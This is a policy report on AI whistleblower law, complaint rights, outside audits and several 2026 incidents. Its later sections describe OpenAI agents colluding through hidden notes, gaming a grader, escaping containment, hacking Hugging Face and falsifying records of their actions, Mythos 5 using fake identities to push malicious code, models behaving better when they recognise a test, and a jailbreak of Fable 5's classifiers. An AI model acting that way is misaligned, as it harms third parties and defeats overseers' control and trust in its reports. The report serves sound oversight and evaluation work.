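| What the reporter hears back | Monthly updates from a large developer's internal channel | "Reasonable updates" from a large developer's internal channel | Acknowledgement within seven days, feedback normally within three months |

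The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) uses almost the same danger test as California, but its definition of catastrophic risk omits a model that evades its developer's control. An employee worried about such a model would have to connect the concern to a weapon, a cyberattack or a serious crime. The rule on danger names no outside recipient, so it is unclear whether the act would protect an employee who went straight to the attorney general. The act took effect in October 2026, gives large developers until 1 January 2027 to open an anonymous internal channel, and caps the penalty at $1,000 per violation. Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* notes that the act does not require developers to disclose anything publicly. Connecticut employees therefore have no state-mandated safety framework whose breach they could report.

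In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive requires a breach of law but sets no minimum level of danger. The need for a breach is less limiting for the most capable general-purpose models, because the Act requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and failing to do so is a breach. Whistleblowers may go to the press if earlier reports brought no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. The directive also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI thinks such protection would help in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI, but the directive itself probably does little for an engineer employed in San Francisco.

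### Protection after the report

In California, an employee dismissed after making a report must prove it more likely than not that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. EU law requires less of the employee, who has to show only that they made a report and then suffered harm at work. The employer must then prove that it acted on other, justified grounds.

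Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued the company in June 2026, alleging that a co-founder fired him just before he was due to present on AI safety to its leaders. Kim alleged in his complaint that neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The wording seems chosen to fit the law in September 2025, when Kim lost his job. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, and California protected reports of lawbreaking but not reports of danger alone. xAI did not immediately comment, and the claims remain allegations.

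In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues stress that almost nobody outside the company can tell which account is right, and that her coworkers will draw their own conclusions. Whichever account is right, a concern about child safety in a consumer product would probably not meet SB 53's danger test.

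SB 53 also lets an employee use the anonymous internal channel in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. LawAI observes that someone who reports an honest hunch, and whose name then leaks, may have used the channel properly and still have no claim under the new section. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, so a successful lawsuit, with damages and legal fees, is the more serious deterrent.

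The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would apply nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill, which has sponsors from both parties, in May 2025. It went to committee and has not passed. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, an employee could report threats to national security, public health or safety. The danger would have to be "substantial and specific", but the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. According to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, employees could complain to the Department of Labor and then sue in federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive them.

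In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment was still a proposal in mid-October. By then the full House had passed its version of the bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

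### The employees' statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the speed of AI development. The number of signatories varied with the date. A copy of the list from the first day had 1,134, Perez counts 1,293, and Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later gave 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

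The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing development. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

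The 2026 letter was a milder challenge to developers' oversight than the 2024 letter, whose signers accused their employers of silencing them. Nobody alleged in 2026 that a particular safeguard had failed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Figures in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggest that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, against 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI division. Anthropic's higher share is hard to interpret because its chief executive was among the signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, thought the text far too soft. He said that if experts disagreed as widely about the safety of a bridge, it would be closed immediately.

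Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy. People stay anonymous for many reasons, but if nearly a quarter do so when supporting a request that their own chief executive might have signed, presumably fewer would put their names to an accusation against that executive's decisions. Six of the thirteen people who criticised their employers in the 2024 letter stayed anonymous.

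The statement placed no legal duty on the government or anyone else to respond, but employees can have political influence without one. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relayed a report in September that one Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated a bipartisan AI safety bill in the Senate. A resignation can be persuasive because the person gives something up, but it also means the company loses someone who could see the next problem.

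### Business customers can stop their own use

A business that uses an AI system can stop using it without having to convince anyone else. Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions. If a deployer has reason to consider that a system may present a risk, it will have to suspend use and report the risk without undue delay to the provider or distributor and to the market surveillance authority.

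A stricter sequence applies after a serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The deployer must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. One practical reason for this order is that the provider can usually diagnose the fault fastest, but it also means the company under suspicion hears of the incident before the regulator does. Article 73 limits the possible harm by forbidding the provider, until it has told the authorities, to alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

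If the hospital with the triage model suspends it, other hospitals go on using the same model and may never hear why, since Article 26 does not require a deployer to warn other deployers. The provider decides whether to go further. Under Article 20, it must investigate the risk with the hospital that reported it, and must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system it considers in breach of the Act. If the provider concludes that the hospital's staffing is at fault, the model stays on the market unless the authority disagrees.

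The hospital's complaint may not reach the company that trained the model. Many products combine one company's software with another's general-purpose model. In that case, the Act treats the firm that sells the triage product as the hospital's provider, and the hospital has no direct channel to the model's developer. Article 89 lets companies that build on a general-purpose model, such as the seller, complain about its developer to the EU's AI Office if they give reasons and identify the rule they think the developer broke. A seller whose whole product depends on that developer may hesitate to complain.

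Business customers have less legal protection than employees. The AI Act does not forbid a provider to drop a customer that complains, so the customer must rely on its contract and on other suppliers. It still has a reason to speak up, because a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower). If the customer is a hospital that breaks the Act by hiding a problem, the Whistleblower Directive can protect nurses who report it.

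The EU's July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties along with the other obligations for high-risk systems. They will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027, and to systems built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, from August 2028.

### Contesting a decision and contesting a system

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan based on a model's output. The law is much better at helping her seek the loan than at helping her stop the bank from using the model, which she might want if she thinks it is inaccurate for people like her.

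Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly what role the system played and the main elements of the decision, but it does not have to change the decision. The EU's data protection law goes further when a company makes a significant decision by purely automated means, because the person can often demand human review and contest the result.

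Colorado is due to introduce a right to human review in 2027. Its original AI act, passed in 2024, let people appeal against adverse decisions in areas such as employment, housing and credit, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature cut that act back in 2026, as Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* describes, but the revised law keeps a right to review.

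Human review can correct a wrong decision without fixing its cause. A reviewer may approve a loan that the model refused, while the model continues to refuse other applicants for the same reason. Reversals would be good evidence about the model if anyone counted them and looked for a pattern. But a right to have one's own case reviewed does not oblige anyone to do this, and most people who win their appeal will have no reason to ask for it.

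Article 85 of the AI Act covers complaints about the system itself. Any person or organisation with grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, whether or not the system has affected them. The authority need only take the complaint into account, and the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. EU law gives stronger rights to people who make data protection complaints. The authority must tell them the outcome, and they can go to court if three months pass without news.

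Because of the Omnibus, the right to complain under Article 85 appears to have begun before most of the duties people would want to complain about. Articles 85 and 86 stand outside the chapter on high-risk systems, and the European Commission's original proposal did not change their starting date of 2 August 2026. People can already complain about practices the Act bans, but not about a hospital's failure to suspend a risky triage model. Article 86 has a similar problem because it depends on a classification of high-risk systems that the Omnibus postponed.

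According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Few outsiders would have much evidence to submit for review. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* defines one type of critical safety incident as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Normally only the developer would know this had happened. Even a victim may lack the essential facts. Hugging Face, for example, detected an attack without knowing whose agents were behind it.

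### How organisations resist public pressure

People without a useful legal route often turn to publicity, protest or the courts. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 such disputes, chosen from 87 candidates found in a public database of AI incidents, earlier research and news reports. The study kept cases in which identifiable people made concrete demands of an identifiable organisation. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. The coders disagreed about twelve cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and settled them after finding more.

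The challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers' organisations, and sometimes regulators that lacked the power to enforce their decisions. Disputes often began with one bad result and widened to the system's design or the organisation's conduct. The organisations being challenged usually resisted, and Pi and colleagues sort their responses into six kinds.

Some organisations denied responsibility. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, said that employers made the hiring decisions. Others denied the harm. An executive at an American eating-disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, and accepted them only when more evidence emerged. Others argued that the challenger had no right to bring the case. Clearview AI,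 a facial-recognition company, claimed that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to a New York company. Organisations also defended the system as the best option available. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, called the algorithm that set school-leavers' grades in 2020 "robust" shortly before the government abandoned it.

The remaining two kinds of response, secrecy and delay, both appear in an Idaho case. The state cut disabled people's care budgets using a formula that it called a trade secret. The claimants could not examine the formula, so they argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. The argument succeeded, and in 2017 a court required the state to replace the formula. Fourteen years after the dispute began, the state had still not fully put the replacement in place.

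Pi and colleagues found five factors that tended to affect the outcome: how clearly people could trace a harm to a responsible party, how visible and united the challengers were, what a change would cost the organisation, whether anyone could enforce a ruling, and how the challengers framed their demand. Strength in one did not make up for weakness in another. Clearview AI largely avoided paying fines from several European authorities because it had no office or assets there. By contrast, four disputes ended within a year, including those over the British grades and the charity's chatbot. In all four, the harm was immediate, and the organisation responsible was obvious and had a cheap alternative.

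A dispute about a frontier developer's safeguards usually has none of those advantages. The feared harm has often not happened yet, and the demand may threaten the company's main business. Pi and colleagues include in this category the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and employees' protests against Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Earlier protests by Google's staff had ended the company's work on Project Maven, a US military contract. But the Nimbus contract prevented Google from withdrawing its services, so pressure from employees could not produce the result they wanted.

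The study cannot show how often public challenges succeed. The researchers chose varied, well-documented cases and stopped when they learned nothing more from new ones, and one of their sources was a set of systems that institutions had already abandoned. Quiet complaints that had no effect are probably missing. The study is more useful for understanding how an organisation is likely to respond. Many of the responses it describes require no false statements. For example, a company can delay a challenge for years by accurately citing a contract, a trade secret or a clause about jurisdiction.

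### Being heard and being able to stop anything

A California judge can temporarily block a developer's retaliation against an employee who warned of a catastrophe, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. But the whistleblower section does not empower the judge to suspend the model. If the employee reported a danger but no breach of law, LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene, the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

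There are good reasons not to give every challenger the power to stop a system. Article 85 is open to a developer's competitors as well as its victims. An employee may misread a test, and even a large group of employees may share a mistaken assumption. A suspension can also hurt people who depend on the system. These are reasons to have someone else examine the evidence before ordering a stop, but they do not justify leaving a serious warning with a recipient who has no duty to examine it or no power to act on it.

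Internal channels come closest to giving employees an enforceable right to an answer. When an employee reports a concern, a large developer in California must tell them each month how its investigation is going and what it has done. Every quarter, it must also show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. That makes it harder for directors to say they did not know. But the company investigates itself, need not pause anything while it does so, and can end the matter by reporting that it found no problem. An employee who disagrees can take the evidence outside the company, but it will help only if someone there can understand it and obtain the rest.

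## Outside evaluators and auditors: who sees the evidence

Outside evaluators test AI models professionally, so they can often understand a warning that a journalist or a state official would not. Getting the rest of the evidence is harder, because the developer holds most of it and usually decides how much to share.

### The three steps of an audit

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an AI audit into three steps, which are developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. Developing an audit means deciding what to examine and what would count as a pass. Different people can take each step, so an audit may be independent at one step and depend heavily on the AI company at another. An honest outsider who runs tests the company chose can easily miss a fault the company never thought to test for.

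An audit may examine how a company makes decisions, how well it protects its systems, or how its model behaves. Tests of the model differ in how much access the evaluator has. In a black-box test the evaluator sees only the model's outputs, in a white-box test they can also examine its internal parameters, and in a grey-box test their access is somewhere in between.

Auditors may be the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, or outsiders independent of it, such as a public body or a university. The most independent auditors are often less efficient. But Stein and colleagues cite research which found that private auditors do poor work when they have a conflict of interest with the company they audit.

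To see how other industries settle this, they compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, covering subjects such as airliners, company accounts and medical software. Governments did more of the auditing themselves where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the evidence was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to check. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

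Stein and colleagues think the most capable AI models are closer to the aviation case. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need inside access, and leave much of the remaining work to private firms under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. Because the comparison describes who audits each industry without measuring whether the audits work, it is better evidence of what governments have found necessary than of what keeps people safe.

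### How the attack on Hugging Face came to light

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face was the first to notice, and no evaluator discovered the break-in. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, one of its customers, asked whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, where agents in a cybersecurity test were attacking the company's infrastructure. Staff did not connect this with Hugging Face until the next day, when they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already revoked two of those credentials during its own investigation and had found the address of an OpenAI system in its records. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental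 attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be revoked.

Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done and OpenAI knew what its agents had stored, so each company had only half of the proof. OpenAI traced the attack four days after Hugging Face announced it, and did not know about the intrusion until a full week after it ended on 13 July.

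OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Its first account, as Perez notes, described a single system that strayed while pursuing its goal in a test. OpenAI gave a fuller version at a security conference on 5 August, and two reports replaced the original account on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), these were OpenAI's 37-page technical report and a 91-page analysis by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

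OpenAI disclosed in its report that its staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. Around the end of the month, an internal team saw some of this activity and also saw agents reaching the internet, which they should not have been able to do. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders correctly traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

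A week later the agents' activity knocked the software store offline, and investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way out. OpenAI says its incident response leaders had not understood the significance of the agents' messages, and accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

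Judging the evidence was a bigger problem than collecting it. By 5 July OpenAI had proof that agents being tested had taken over part of its research environment, and it treated this as a fault to repair before testing continued.

### What METR and Redwood Research could see

METR tests AI models and investigates incidents, and Redwood Research works on AI safety. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible. They worked together on ways to fool the grading program, and most went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the grading worked than to steal answers. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI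 agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the 700 attackers with the earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible.

A single stray agent would suggest a gap in containment. But hundreds of agents divided up the work even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, which suggests that the company had misjudged what its models would do together.

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. METR's researchers concentrated on the final week. The scope excluded the May warnings, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's handling of the incident and its plans to prevent another. The researchers could ask for data but relied on OpenAI to supply it.

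OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned. It had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196, using a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. If the researchers had left after the two days originally planned, they would have studied a much narrower sample chosen by the company.

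OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the researchers' private report. The researchers say OpenAI cut nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 of credit. Future access was probably a greater source of pressure than money, because even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer to invite it back. METR acknowledges that its researchers worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The researchers stand by their findings, and they deserve praise for disclosing the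 pressure.

The agents under investigation had tried to tamper with the evidence. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of an agent's actions, though all the examples the researchers found were small experiments. By the time OpenAI copied the message board, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held it. The researchers think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but they cannot rule it out.

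The three researchers could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the researchers missed for some time. One agent summarised an attempt to plant malicious code at Hugging Face without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. The researchers noticed no deliberate lying by the agents but are not confident that they would have detected it. Relying on the audited company's model to read the evidence makes an outside audit less independent, although this one would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

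The public still depends mostly on OpenAI for evidence about the company's oversight, as opposed to its agents' behaviour. The accounts of the ignored alarm and the decision to resume testing come from OpenAI's own report, which METR and Redwood did not see before publication and did not check. OpenAI says it brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, to help validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for the company's lawyers. The admissions are believable because they are embarrassing, but nobody outside the company has published a test of whether they are complete.

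A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and thought Congress should consider requiring this if it was not granted voluntarily. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of AI agents misbehaving. METR also wants more access, with outsiders leading or reviewing investigations of the worst incidents and free to run the models and analyse their training data.

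Anthropic agreed to broader terms with METR for the incidents in which its models broke into real systems from a partner's misconfigured test environment. Anthropic (2026) says METR may read transcripts from outside the incident period and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension.

Gathering transcripts for METR's review led Anthropic to a batch that its original search had missed, which contained a further incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. It also withdrew part of its first explanation, that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. After fuller analysis, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite plentiful evidence against it, and that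 the company should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

### A test that went wrong in the evaluator's hands

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, which makes it more independent of developers than a firm they hire. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident during a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

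In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. The institute's security staff noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within an hour. The institute found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several instances little more than human vigilance had prevented it.

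AISI accepted much of the blame. It had connected the agents to the internet and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think the task had no legitimate solution. The institute said it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

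Anthropic's first response also directed attention to the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted the company's call for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. The two organisations then investigated separately but shared evidence and discussed their findings. A few researchers on each side saw complete transcripts, and a larger group saw redacted ones.

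Anthropic and the UK AISI published their accounts on the same day in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees with the institute on the essential facts. It reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and notes that the open internet connection was intentional.

An experiment by the institute's researchers helps to divide the responsibility. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned the model to the moment before it submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of its earlier work, adding as many as sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A simulator supplied all the responses, so nobody was at risk. With all sixteen additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every trial, even though, when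 asked directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

The researchers rightly emphasise those three, but the other 22 also matter, because they suggest that a plain prohibition, which AISI had not given, might well have prevented the attack. Both organisations' measures had failed. AISI controlled the network, the instructions and the monitoring, so it was responsible for failing to contain the agents. Anthropic was responsible for training a model that would not deceive and attack strangers even if nobody had forbidden it, and it remained responsible for that after the filters were switched off at AISI's request.

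AISI and Anthropic have both come close to saying this. AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic wrote, in discussing its other incidents, that Claude should behave properly when other protections fail.

Anthropic suspects that newer models did better because changes in training reduced biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues think that the improvement in one recent model, Opus 5.5, may come partly from its awareness that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) treats this as the main disagreement between the two. Test awareness matters to every outside evaluator, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can get a better evaluation than it deserves. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously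 even when the model says that it is in a simulation.

AISI was also investigating itself, much as developers do. It disclosed the incident within a week and is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. METR has now examined, or agreed to examine, incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Its experience is valuable, but if every difficult case went to METR, there would be no obvious replacement if it made a serious mistake or lost a developer's cooperation.

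### Who should choose the auditor

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies and setting coordinated checkpoints for models' capabilities. Perez records that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to admitting outside evaluators.

In the Hugging Face case, METR's researchers arrived on 29 July, more than two weeks after the intrusion had ended. An evaluator already on site could have seen the alarm on 27 June and asked why the run was continuing. This would depend on whether the company let evaluators see security alerts as well as test results, and on whether the company could remove them for asking too many questions. Perez objects that the proposal concerns the pace of development and doesn't settle how anyone would stop a system already in operation.

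The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September 2026, relies on auditors whom the companies hire. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and engage outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so a company may hire its auditor a month before anyone has settled the standards that an audit would presumably apply.

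Other proposals would have the government license the auditors. AI Frontiers' essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the leading version. The state would set the required safety results, and licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations would compete to certify that developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a related scheme that he compares to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

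The argument for private verifiers is that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. Private specialists are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to improve their standards. AISI's incident gives this argument some support, since even a technically strong public body let its precautions fall behind the models it was testing.

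The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit the companies' risk management and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813 would have offered optional certification by private bodies accredited by the state attorney general, with protection from some lawsuits in return. It failed in this year's session. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program that lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help a company in court but not fully protect it.

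The essay objects that in all these schemes the developer would typically choose and pay its own verifier. A strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one, so competition might lower standards. Licensing limits the damage only if the government notices poor work and is willing to withdraw licences.

The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money, which gives it a reason to look hard for problems. This should work best for losses the insurer can afford. The argument is less convincing for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the insurer, because the insurer can lose only what it has, however much others lose.

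Another solution is to have developers pay for audits without choosing the auditor. Stein and colleagues suggest creating a pool of audit firms, assigning them work according to their expertise, and funding it through both industry fees and the public budget. An auditor that expected its next assignment from a public body would have less reason to please the company it was auditing, though it would still need access to the company's records.

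Perez therefore wants supervising authorities and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence on which an order to stop a system would be based. Such a right would have changed METR's position at OpenAI more than a fee would. The researchers could have asked about the May warnings, and would have had less reason to worry that a severe report might keep them or others from being invited next time. But the evidence would still have been hard to interpret, because it included thousands of pages that only AI could read in time and records that the agents might have altered.

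### What an evaluator can do with a bad finding

The arrangements also differ in what happens when an evaluator concludes that safeguards have failed.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI invited them; no fee, but free credits | Publication, after OpenAI's redactions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body; relies on developers' cooperation | Publication and discussion with the developer |
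| Embedded evaluators | Companies agree to admit them | No settled power to stop a system in use |
| White House Accord | Companies hire their auditors | Voluntary commitments, so the response rests largely with the company |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer hires a licensed verifier | Report to federal overseers |
| SB 813 (failed) | Developer hires an accredited verifier | No certificate, and so no protection from lawsuits |
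| Perez's proposal | Access comes from the law | Evidence for an authority that can order a stop |

Publication worked fairly well in the summer of 2026, when it corrected the story of a single stray agent within five weeks. It is slower and less certain when a developer can cut the text, and it reaches customers and officials only after the evaluator has finished. A report to an authority can stay confidential, so it can include more of the evidence. In the EU, a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office. But a report accomplishes little if the authority lacks the staff to understand it or the power to act.

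Refusing a certificate is the closest an evaluator comes to imposing a sanction itself. Under SB 813, though, a developer without a certificate could have kept selling its model and accepted the risk of losing in court.

None of these evaluators had the legal authority to block a model on their own. Government testers may still have more influence than their formal powers give them. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the US government's request. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements that give it early access to models. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill later may find such a request hard to refuse, even when the evidence behind it would not persuade a court.

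## How much evidence is enough: the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two weeks before news of the GPT-5.6 delay, the US government gave Anthropic an order restricting two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way around their safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. The two sides largely agreed that the bypass worked but disagreed about how much it proved.

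### From release to return

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests. Anthropic deliberately set these to block many requests that were probably harmless. It also warned at launch that probably no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

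Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, adds that researchers at several other companies reportedly had similar success, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic's chief executive had already resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

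Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, whether inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

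### What each side claimed

The government published no finding. Perez notes that it has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) could report only that an official had confirmed who sent the letter. According to CNAS, the administration's public case was that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak.

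Anthropic complained the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It argued that the bypass was narrow because it unlocked one specific behaviour, whereas a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It added that testers, including the US government's, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new.

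It did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted the power to come from a statute, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

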